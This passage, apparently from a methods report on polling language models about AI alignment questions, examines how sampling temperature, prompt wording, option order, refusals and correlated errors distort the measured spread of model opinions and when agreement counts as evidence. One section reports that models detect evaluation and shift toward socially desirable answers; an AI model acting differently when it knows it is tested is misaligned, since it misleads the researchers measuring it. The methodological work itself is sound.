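The rise was small partly because Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in half the runs. Phi-3's answers depended heavily on the order, which adds variance at any temperature. Williams and colleagues also tested no temperature above 1, so their results don't cover the higher settings where Mistral and Llama changed most.

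Their other system, OpinionGPT, consists of versions of Phi-3 fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums for particular groups. Its variance was higher at every temperature but rose just as little, from 0.104 to 0.112. Both systems, especially OpinionGPT, gave markedly more invalid answers at higher temperatures. At 0.9, the temperature Williams and colleagues chose for their main results, between 6% and 14% of OpinionGPT's answers were invalid, depending on the group, compared with fewer than 3% of people's answers.

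Invalid answers become more common as the temperature rises because a model samples from its whole vocabulary, not just from the survey's options. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a valid option 99% probability and spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens. The irrelevant tokens' combined probability rises to 50% at temperature 1.5 and 91% at temperature 2. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because real models spread the remainder much less evenly and many services discard the least likely tokens before sampling. But it still limits how far a researcher can usefully raise the temperature.

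### Extra variety that doesn't resemble people

Simulated respondents can give valid answers to each question but combine them in ways no person would. To test for this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent's answers to 100 survey questions as one point. They divided the distance from real people to the nearest simulated respondent by the distance from real people to the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated group covers the population as well as another sample of people would.

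All six models scored above 1, and changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 moved each model's score by at most 0.033. Temperature had a larger effect on the reverse measure, the distance from simulated respondents to the nearest real person. For Qwen3.5 9B, this ratio rose from 0.81 to 1.09 on the World Values Survey, so its simulated respondents went from being unusually close to real people to being further from them than real people are from each other. The ratio also clearly rose for GPT-5.4 nano and gpt-oss-20b, but barely changed for the other three models.

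Higher temperatures sometimes spread the simulated respondents out, but didn't bring them any closer to the real people the model had been missing. Kumagae and Kaneko measured whole sets of answers, so their result doesn't rule out a better match on a single question. But a poll of models on all 14 of CaML's statements could have the same problem, because a high-temperature run might combine views on interpretability, s-risks and animal suffering that no researcher holds together, even if the spread on each statement looked about right.

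### Models without a temperature setting

Many current models don't let researchers choose the temperature. Of the 205 models in Dai and Fan's catalogue, 33 offered no control over it: 27 OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, five Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and one Google model. These 33 include many of the most capable models, which people would most want to poll on alignment.

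OpenAI's models returned an error for the temperature setting. Some of the others accepted the setting but ignored it, so a study could report running every model at temperature 0 and nobody would notice the mistake.

A researcher's control over temperature may also depend on how they call the model. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature of GPT-5.4 nano, which belongs to the GPT-5 family, and its answers did change. They had turned off its reasoning, which may be why the setting worked. Each model is therefore worth testing before a poll, for example by asking it to pick a number from 1 to 10 fifty times at the lowest temperature and fifty times at the highest.

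Spreads are hard to compare between developers when some don't let users set the temperature. The invented model with a peak at +2 has a standard deviation of 1.6 at temperature 0.7 and 2.0 at temperature 1. If two developers' models both had that model's underlying probabilities, but one ran at 0.7 and the other at a fixed default of 1, the second would show a standard deviation 25% larger.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees. They requested a temperature of 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 family ran at their providers' defaults. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, also in the study, probably did too, since Dai and Fan report that both models reject the temperature setting.

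Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later repeated the questionnaires 20 times for 30 simulated employees. With the simulated employees as respondents, the ICC ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models. Differences in temperature may account for some of that range, so it doesn't show how much the models themselves differ in consistency.

Differences in sampling temperature affect averages less than spreads. In Dai and Fan's tests, nine models without temperature control gave counting limits that varied by only 0.7% to 6% between scans, although their individual replies at a given length agreed no more often than chance would predict. Each limit summarises many replies, so the randomness mostly cancels out. If opinions behave the same way, researchers can still compare models' average answers when temperatures differ, but should be much more careful about comparing how much each model's answers vary between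 runs.

The simplest policy is to run every model at its provider's default settings, as Kauk did. The results then describe the models as most people use them, though differences between models could still come from their settings rather than their opinions. If a model accepts a temperature setting, a researcher can repeat the poll at a few temperatures and report whether the conclusion changes.

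Reasoning effort is often adjustable when temperature isn't, but it also affects the answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko raised it for GPT-5.4 nano and gpt-oss-20b, the simulated respondents moved closer to typical human profiles. If a poll compares models at different reasoning levels, readers could mistake the effect of those levels for a difference between developers.

### Token probabilities, samples and stated distributions

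To make the measured spread depend less on temperature, researchers can read the probability of each answer letter directly, as Santurkar and colleagues do. This takes one call, has no sampling noise, and lets them calculate the spread at any temperature from the formula. It also reveals unlikely options that sampling can miss, because an option with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred runs.

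But many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and an answer may be longer than one token. Rodriguez and colleagues give both as reasons for using repeated runs instead. Reading probabilities also works badly for models that reason first. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the probabilities show how sure the model is after that particular line of reasoning, not how often other lines would have led to a different answer. To measure that, a researcher would need to generate many reasoning texts and average the answer probabilities that follow them.

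Repeated samples work with any model and any length of answer, including answers given after reasoning. They show what users would see, along with refusals and invalid replies. But the spread depends on the temperature, so a result means little unless the researcher reports the setting and whether it took effect.

The remaining option is to ask the model to describe a distribution in words, for example by asking how many of 100 alignment researchers would choose each rating. Temperature can still add noise to the numbers, but it doesn't directly determine the width of the distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister et al., 2024) found that distributions stated this way were closer to human ones than those taken from token probabilities, though the models it tested are now old. Kumagae and Kaneko say they didn't examine verbalized sampling, a newer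 technique in which a model lists several answers with a probability for each.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested how well perfectly accurate distributions would do. One of their baselines drew each answer independently from the real human distribution for that question. It covered real people better than all six models did under the main settings, with a ratio of 1.16 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.20 to 1.28 for the models. But it still did clearly worse than another human sample. Even a model that stated every question's distribution correctly would leave out which views people tend to hold together.

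A model that states a distribution of researchers' views is predicting what other people think, while repeated samples give the model's own answer. If the model has seen a published survey, it may just be recalling the result.

Researchers can ask a model directly for its uncertainty, as Kauk did, instead of inferring it from repeated samples. Repeated samples can hide this uncertainty, because a model that gives interpretability tools a 70% chance of holding might choose "they will hold" in every run. It therefore makes sense for a poll on alignment cruxes to ask each model for a probability as well as a rating, and to ask it separately to predict researchers' answers.

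## How prompt phrasing changes the measured spread

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers to the same prompt more consistent, but it can also make them depend more on the wording of the question. Suppose a model that answers in one token agrees with the interpretability statement in 55% of runs under one wording and 45% under another. At temperature 0, it always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models that judge which of two responses is better. For one Qwen model, the chance that two calls with the same prompt would disagree fell from 35% at temperature 1 to less than 1% at temperature 0, while variation between wordings rose almost fivefold.

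Prompt phrasing can bias the measured spread of AI opinions in either direction when it is compared with the spread among human experts. If a poll uses a single prompt that pushes every model towards the same answer, the models look more alike than they are. If it pools answers to many wordings, a model whose answer changes with each wording looks like several respondents who disagree.

### Wording and tone

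Two prompts can mean the same thing and still get different answers from a model. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) followed pairs of such prompts through small models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the internal representations of the two prompts were almost identical at first and moved further apart from layer to layer. Across the models, the template around a question usually affected the next-token scores more than the question itself.

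This matters for Kauk's result because the prompt contained much more than the survey question. It also listed four causes, with examples such as bioterrorism, autonomous weapons and AIs that only appear to be under control. These specific examples might raise the models' estimates or make them more similar. Kauk ran a pilot with an earlier version of the prompt but didn't analyse the results, so the size of any effect is unknown.

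Nguyen and Ahmad compared the effect of phrasing with the differences between models. They asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, about subjects such as happiness, trust, God and abortion. Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average person or a world citizen. In an alignment poll, a friendly prompt might be "Please share your thoughts on interpretability tools", and a combative one might be "Pick a number and stop hedging".

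They also ran one of the 30 prompts ten times on each model with different random seeds, the starting values that determine a model's random draws. For each model and question, they then calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed SD + prompt SD) / between-model SD

The seed SD is the standard deviation across the ten repeats, the prompt SD is the standard deviation across answers to the 30 prompts, and the between-model SD is the standard deviation across the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio is deliberately strict, because adding the seed and prompt SDs overstates their combined noise.

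The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model–question pairs and exceeded 2 in 14 of them. Three more pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o was above 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on only two, although both come from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was above 1 on one question. Yet when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it gave a different answer than it had to the reference prompt under 25 of the other 29 prompts.

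Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on a two-dimensional map that researchers use to compare countries' values. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1.

These figures may not carry over to the models people would most want to poll on alignment. Nine of the 12 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the prompts were in English. Anthropic's interface doesn't let researchers set a seed, so Claude's ratios are lower bounds. GPT-4o ran at its default temperature, so the differences between its answers to the 30 prompts include some run noise, which the ratio also includes as seed SD. Every prompt also told the model it was human, so the study doesn't show how much a model's own stated view varies.

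A high ratio of within-model to between-model spread can also mean that the models agree. Kauk's ICC of 0.54 implies that the standard deviation between runs was about 0.92 times that between models, so the ratio for a typical model would be about 0.9 even without rewording the question. Runs of the same model varied by only about 4 percentage points, but the models' averages were almost as close together.

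### The order of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. They shuffled the answer options and measured how often each model chose whichever one had the letter A:

A-bias = probability of choosing "A" − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. An unbiased model scores 0, because each option gets the letter A equally often. Every model had a substantial bias. When the researchers averaged over the different orders, the answers tended towards an even split between the options, even though people's answers are lopsided on some of the questions.

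The same models could have looked united or divided, depending on how the answer options were ordered. Models that favour "A" would have agreed on whichever option came first if the order was fixed, while their pooled answers would have resembled those of a deeply divided population if it was shuffled. Either result would have been weak evidence of the models' views.

Those models are long out of date, but the order of the options also affects later ones. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. When Williams and colleagues reversed the order of the options for Phi-3, its average answer moved by about 0.2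 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be two points on CaML's scale. According to *GYROval*, researchers still dispute the direction of the bias, but not that it is large.

The best evidence for current models comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million calls. In yes-or-no questions, Gemini models leaned towards the option printed first, while Claude models leaned towards the last one wherever the effect was sizeable. If a poll asked whether interpretability tools will hold or fail, and always printed "hold" first, similar leanings could make the two developers' models appear to disagree. Randomising the order would remove this false disagreement. Some models leaned the other way when Huang changed the labels, so the direction isn't a fixed trait of a developer.

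### Yes, no and free text

A yes-or-no question can also favour one of the two words. To detect this, Huang asked both whether a model approved of an action and whether it opposed it. The same method works for interpretability. Suppose a model says yes to "Can deceptive AIs hide from the tools?" in 30% of runs. Asked "Will the tools catch deceptive AIs?", it says no in 90% of runs, which is the same opinion expressed with the other word. Write p₁ for the first share and p₂ for the second:

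leaning = p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = +0.2

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂ = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6

Both results can range from −1 to +1. The model's answers lean slightly towards the view that AIs can hide, but they are strongly biased towards the word "no". A poll with only the first question would report 30% agreement, and one with only the second would report 90%.

Huang measured a pull of −0.91 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the option printed last. Reasoning removed most of the total pull. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had a pull of only −0.08 without reasoning, so it looked consistent. But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna showed a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. More reasoning reduced this to +0.22.

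CaML worded each of its statements in only one direction. If several models tend to affirm whatever a question proposes, that shared habit will look like shared opinion in such a poll. The effect is largest when a model is nearly undecided and almost disappears when the model leans strongly one way. Models are probably nearly undecided on many contested alignment questions, so answers to those questions may be especially affected.

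Rating scales are less sensitive to phrasing than yes-or-no questions. When Huang varied the scale and wording of rating questions, each model's position typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, or roughly half a point to one point on CaML's scale. This variation is small compared with the panel's standard deviation of 2.6, but not compared with the standard deviation of 0.65 that models would have if they agreed as closely as they do on extinction.

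Free text avoids answer labels. Huang had models describe their decisions in their own words, then used models from two developers to classify each reply. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The results also matched the ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. But these models were choosing an action in a moral dilemma, and models may take a clear position less readily on whether interpretability tools will work. Free text also records the direction of an opinion better than its strength, so it can't replace the panel's scale in a comparison of spread.

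### Whose view the prompt asks for

"How likely is it that deceptive AIs can hide?" and "What do alignment researchers think about this?" are different questions, even though they look like rewordings. Suppose a model always answers +3 to the first and 0 to the second. Pooling equal numbers of answers to each question gives a standard deviation of 1.5, even though the model's answer to each question never varies.

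Personas cause a similar problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail at a time in the descriptions of their simulated Lithuanian employees. Changing the job role moved answers by 0.49 of the human standard deviation, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between such groups. Changing education level moved answers by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Changing gender moved them by only 0.06.

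The models' answers differed between some personas about as much as real people's answers do. If a poll tells a model to be an interpretability researcher in some runs and a professor who doubts AI risk in others, much of the resulting disagreement comes from the prompt writer's choice of personas.

### Hints about the preferred answer

"Don't you agree that deceptive AIs will be able to hide?" suggests that the asker wants a yes, and people tend to agree with such questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Braun with 37,975 question variations, some of which began with "do you agree" or "don't you agree". In English, the models leaned towards "no". The 2026 benchmark's own results varied by model, with some strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. A leading question could therefore either widen or narrow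 the measured spread of model opinions.

A prompt can also reveal that it is part of a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many items of a personality questionnaire the models saw. The models could detect that they were being evaluated, and their answers were biased towards socially desirable traits. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) suggests that training on human feedback may cause this bias.

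A model that sees all 14 of CaML's statements at once might recognise that it is taking a survey about AI risk and give the answers that sound most responsible. If most models did this, the spread of their answers would shrink. Putting each statement in a separate call reveals less about the survey's purpose, though even a single statement about deceptive AIs may reveal a lot.

### Refusals and middle answers

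Refusals can distort the spread because models don't refuse at random. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. If the models that refuse an alignment question would have given unusual answers, the measured spread will be too small.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise its noise-to-signal ratio. AceGPT sometimes refused to say how important God is, so Nguyen and Ahmad initially asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the question had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, without changing the models or the rest of the procedure, the median fell to 0.95, the sixth highest.

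Hedged answers are harder to spot because they look like valid data. When Rupprecht and colleagues removed the "don't know" option, the answers of some of the smaller models shifted slightly towards the middle of the scale. Adding a neutral option moved the larger models' answers towards the middle. On scales with eleven options, eight of the nine models chose the middle option significantly more often than any other.

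CaML's scale also has eleven points, so models might cluster at the midpoint, 0, because of the scale rather than because they hold balanced views. That would make them look more united than they are. Researchers could check this by asking the same models for a probability, or by repeating the poll on a scale with no midpoint. If their answers then spread out, the scale was probably responsible for the cluster.

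Pressing a model to answer doesn't reliably reduce refusals. Rupprecht and colleagues added a sentence saying that the question was very important to their research and that the model had better not refuse, which made Qwen2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 6B refuse more often. It is safer to offer an "unsure" option and count refusals separately for each model and wording.

### One statement in three wordings

The following numbers are invented. Three models rate three versions of the interpretability statement from −5 to +5: the original, one saying that the tools will miss what deceptive AIs hide, and one saying that the tools will find it. Ratings of the last version have their signs reversed, so a positive number always means agreement that AIs can hide. Each entry averages enough runs to make noise between runs negligible.

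| Model | Original | "Tools will miss it" | "Tools will find it" (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +2 |
| B | +2.5 | +1.5 | −1 | +1 |
| C | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Model A's answer falls from +4.5 to 0 as the wording changes. A and B are two points apart in the original wording but give the same answer in the second, so someone who used only the second would conclude that they agree exactly. Pooling all nine answers gives a standard deviation of 1.97, which someone might report as a wide range of opinion.

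To separate the two effects, first subtract each column's average from the answers in it. This removes the shift that all three models share:

| Model | Original | "Tools will miss it" | "Tools will find it" (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The remaining variation within each row is the interaction between model and wording. The squared distances from the row averages add up to 1, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives an interaction variance of 0.25. The row averages have a variance of 1, which includes a third of the interaction variance, so the variance between models is 1 − 0.25/3, or 0.92. The column averages in the first table have a variance of 4, so the same correction gives a variance between wordings of 4 − 0.25/3, or 3.92.

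Wording accounts for 77% of the total variance, differences between models for 18% and the interaction for 5%. CaML's panellists all read the same wording, so their spread can include individual reactions to it but not a shift shared by everyone. The comparable figure for the models therefore combines the model and interaction variances, giving √(0.92 + 0.25), or 1.08, little more than half of the pooled 1.97.

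Treating wording as a random factor means treating these three versions as a sample of the many a researcher could have written. This makes the overall average of +1 much less certain. Its standard error is about 1.3, compared with 0.6 if these were the only wordings of interest.

In the example, the three models have noise-to-signal ratios between 1.8 and 2.3, so all of them count as too noisy. Yet A never scores below B, and B never scores below C. The ratio counts a shift shared by every model as noise, although such a shift cancels out when the models answer the same prompt. A ratio above 1 is a good reason to distrust one model's score on its own, but it doesn't show that a comparison between models is unreliable.

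Real data also contain run noise, which inflates the interaction. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 and each entry averages four runs, the noise adds 4/4 = 1 to the interaction variance, four times the true variance in this example. The analyst can estimate this amount from the repeated runs and subtract it. Feng and colleagues tested such a correction by giving identical prompts different labels. With two calls for each combination of prompt and order, the uncorrected estimate showed a wording effect even though the prompts were identical, while the corrected estimate was close to zero. On another set of judgments, the correction reversed which of two models appeared more sensitive to wording.

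### Phrasing a fair comparison

Researchers should fix a poll's wordings before they see any answers, because anyone who tries several wordings and keeps one can choose the result. About half of the ten wordings in the earlier design could state the opposite of the claim, so that a model's tendency to agree with statements mostly cancels out. Language models can draft the alternatives, but people should check that each one still tests the same claim, as Rupprecht and colleagues did.

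One of the ten is the original human wording, which should change as little as possible. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) is a good example because it gave its models the same text in the same language as its human participants, except that it added a short instruction to reply with only a number and removed a line saying how many cases they would rate. It also ran a version of the scale with the labels in reverse order.

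Each call should randomize the order of the options or the direction of the scale, and the analysis should then convert the answers back. According to *GYROval*, neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes the bias. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to language models, can automatically reverse or shuffle options and change their labels. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also varies whether a model replies with an option's number or its full text, which is another easy check.

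The comparison with people uses the original wording, and the other nine wordings are used to check whether the result depends on it. If the models' answers vary much less than the panel's under all ten, phrasing is unlikely to explain the difference. If this happens only under the original wording, that wording may have made the models' answers more similar.

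## When agreement among models is evidence

If thirty models from ten developers all rated the interpretability statement at +2 or +3, it would be tempting to conclude that deceptive AIs probably can hide from the tools. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Competence: each model is more likely to be right than wrong on this question.
2. Independence: once we fix whether the statement is true, one model's error doesn't make another model's error more likely.
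3. Agreement: many models give the same answer.

If all three hold, the shared answer is probably right, unless it was very improbable to begin with.

The argument works best for claims that are either true or false, like the interpretability statement. It is harder to apply to the 10% probability of extinction that Kauk's models gave, because that estimate wouldn't necessarily be wrong if extinction never happened. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) allow that a probability could be correct to the degree that it resembles the objective or rational one, but they expect this use of "correct" to be more controversial.

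### What independence is worth

Suppose ten respondents each have a 60% chance of being right about a claim, whether it is true or false, and all ten say it is true. Each is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to say so if the claim is true as if it is false. If their errors are independent, these factors multiply, and the ten answers raise the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Someone who started at 50% should move to 98%. If the ten are copies that always answer alike, the last nine answers add nothing, so the odds rise only by a factor of 1.5 and the same person should move to 60%.

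When independent respondents disagree, opposing answers cancel. If each answer changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, a vote of eight to two multiplies them by 1.5⁶, or about 11. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of such a vote among ten models, in which three of the eight in the majority share a blind spot. If those three count as one, the vote becomes six to two and the factor falls to about 5.

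The classic result about such votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement, in which a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above 50%, and is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101.

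The theorem also implies that if members are usually wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. If independent members are each right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Ten agreeing answers from such members divide the odds that the shared answer is correct by 58, which is strong evidence against it.

Competence can also make up for a lack of numbers. One respondent who is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99, while ten independent respondents who agree and are each right 60% of the time multiply them by about 58. Models that count as only one or two respondents could therefore still provide strong evidence, but because of their reliability rather than the number that agree.

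### Competence on an open question

Models often do well on questions with known answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models scored between 58% and 91%, and guessing would have given 25%. But when the same models wrote their own answers to other legal questions, none averaged more than 0.45 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1. Models that do well on one kind of question may do poorly on another, even in the same field.

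Forecasting resembles an open crux more closely, because nobody knows the answer when the question is first asked. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The three models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, and the website's human community scored 0.084.

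Some of the models' success probably came from training data that included the outcomes. When Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, their scores worsened to between 0.21 and 0.25, hardly better than always answering 50%. This filter also removes questions that the models forecast correctly without knowing the outcome, so their real skill probably lies between the original and filtered scores. All three also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These models are old, and newer ones may forecast better, but there is no comparable record for alignment cruxes.

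### Why separate answers can still be dependent

Answers from separate runs or separate models can be dependent even though no run or model sees another's answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this kind of dependence with jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, learning that one juror voted to acquit makes it more likely that the day was sunny, and so more likely that the next juror voted to acquit too, although neither juror influenced the other. Language models' answers can likewise share influences, such as training text, post-training methods and the wording of the prompt.

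Holding these common causes fixed might restore independence. If we group questions by how helpful the training text is, the models' remaining errors within each group may well be independent. But in some groups the text will be misleading, and the models will usually be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the steps that make one of these premises plausible tend to undermine the other.

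Suppose the training text is a good guide on two-thirds of questions, where each model is right 80% of the time, and misleading on the other third, where each model is right only 20% of the time. Each model is still right 60% of the time overall, as before, and errors are independent within each group of questions. But ten agreeing models now multiply the odds that their answer is right by only 2, instead of 58. Adding more models cannot raise this factor, because they tend to be wrong together whenever the text is misleading. The majority answer among a very large number of models is right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for one model.

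Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a general theorem of this kind, in which large crowds can be wrong but are still better than small groups. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar limit for language models:

lowest possible error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here a is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which determine whether each one gets a question right. If every model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, combining any number of them leaves an error rate of at least 12%.

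### Do dependent experts add anything?

Philosophers have asked the same question about human experts. In Goldman (2001), *Experts*, the central example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers who share it give us no further reason to accept it. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only under this condition:

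P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

In the invented example, once one model has called the statement true, a second model agrees 73% of the time if the statement is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second model's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.73/0.60, or about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for an independent model.

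Goldman describes two ways a second expert can meet the condition. The expert might rely on separate evidence, such as another experiment, or might examine the first expert's reasons and be ready to reject them. Models in an ordinary poll have little separate evidence, because they were trained on much the same text. A model that works through the arguments before answering might meet the condition in the second way, if it would have reached a different answer had the arguments been bad.

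The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has defended the value of dependent opinions. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses her view using a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. Chad's agreement adds some evidence for the answer if he first checks it, or checks that Beth is good at logic, but adds none if he copies blindly. Lackey attributes the lack of evidence from blind copying to Chad's irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

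Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by how they strut, and one person does so by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, an observer should consider male and female equally likely. On Barnett's account, two opinions count as one if learning the first lets you predict the second with certainty. Models that learned the same way of thinking about deception from the same text may be more like the millions than like independent experts.

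In *When experts disagree*, Coady also argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. But Goldman, Lackey and Barnett all accept that blind copying adds no evidence, so the value of the models' agreement as evidence depends on how they came to agree.

### Correlated errors where the answers are known

A narrow spread of answers doesn't by itself show that errors are correlated. Accurate respondents with independent errors also give similar answers, because they are all close to the truth. Conversely, if one model's estimates are always ten points above another's, their answers differ but their errors are perfectly correlated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not mere spread. Measuring those errors requires questions with known answers.

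Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the agreement above chance may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and might fool people too.

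More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is that the best models mostly miss questions with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Whatever the cause, polling only the most capable models would produce more competent answers, but their errors would probably be less independent.

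Polling models from more developers may not help much either. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but on the smaller leaderboard this effect was only 2 percentage points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested models that judge which of two responses is better, found about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same provider.

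#### Forecasts and rough estimates

Spiro defined a model's forecasting error as its probability minus the outcome, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three pairs of models. By the effective-number formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent respondents. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. For human forecasters, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

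But this measure exaggerates the dependence that matters for the argument, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the questions resolve as yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's numbers have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. That is higher than the models' 0.77, even though the forecasts are unrelated.

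The figure of 1.2 therefore measures how little is gained by averaging the three forecasts, not how many independent votes they are worth. A better test of the independence premise would correlate the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The human range also comes from other research, not from the same 568 questions, so differences in method may explain some of the gap between people and models.

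*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closer to the right measure. Fifteen models with publicly available weights answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself would make their errors correlate. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation between different models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69.

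They also tested groups of thirty runs of the same model. Combining the thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. When runs could see one another's answers and revise their own, the spread within a group fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed.

The study doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute, although an audit suggested that the answer key was not the main source. The models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters.

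The table shows how many independent respondents a group is equivalent to at different correlations. The correlation of 0.59 is between single answers from different models in the Fermi study, before the researchers removed the trend.

| Correlation between errors | 3 respondents | 10 respondents | 30 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (human forecasters, low end) | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
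| 0.3 (human forecasters, high end) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.59 (models, Fermi questions) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 (models, forecasts) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

#### The vote on Colombian law

On the Colombian-law questions, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If 15 models of the same accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

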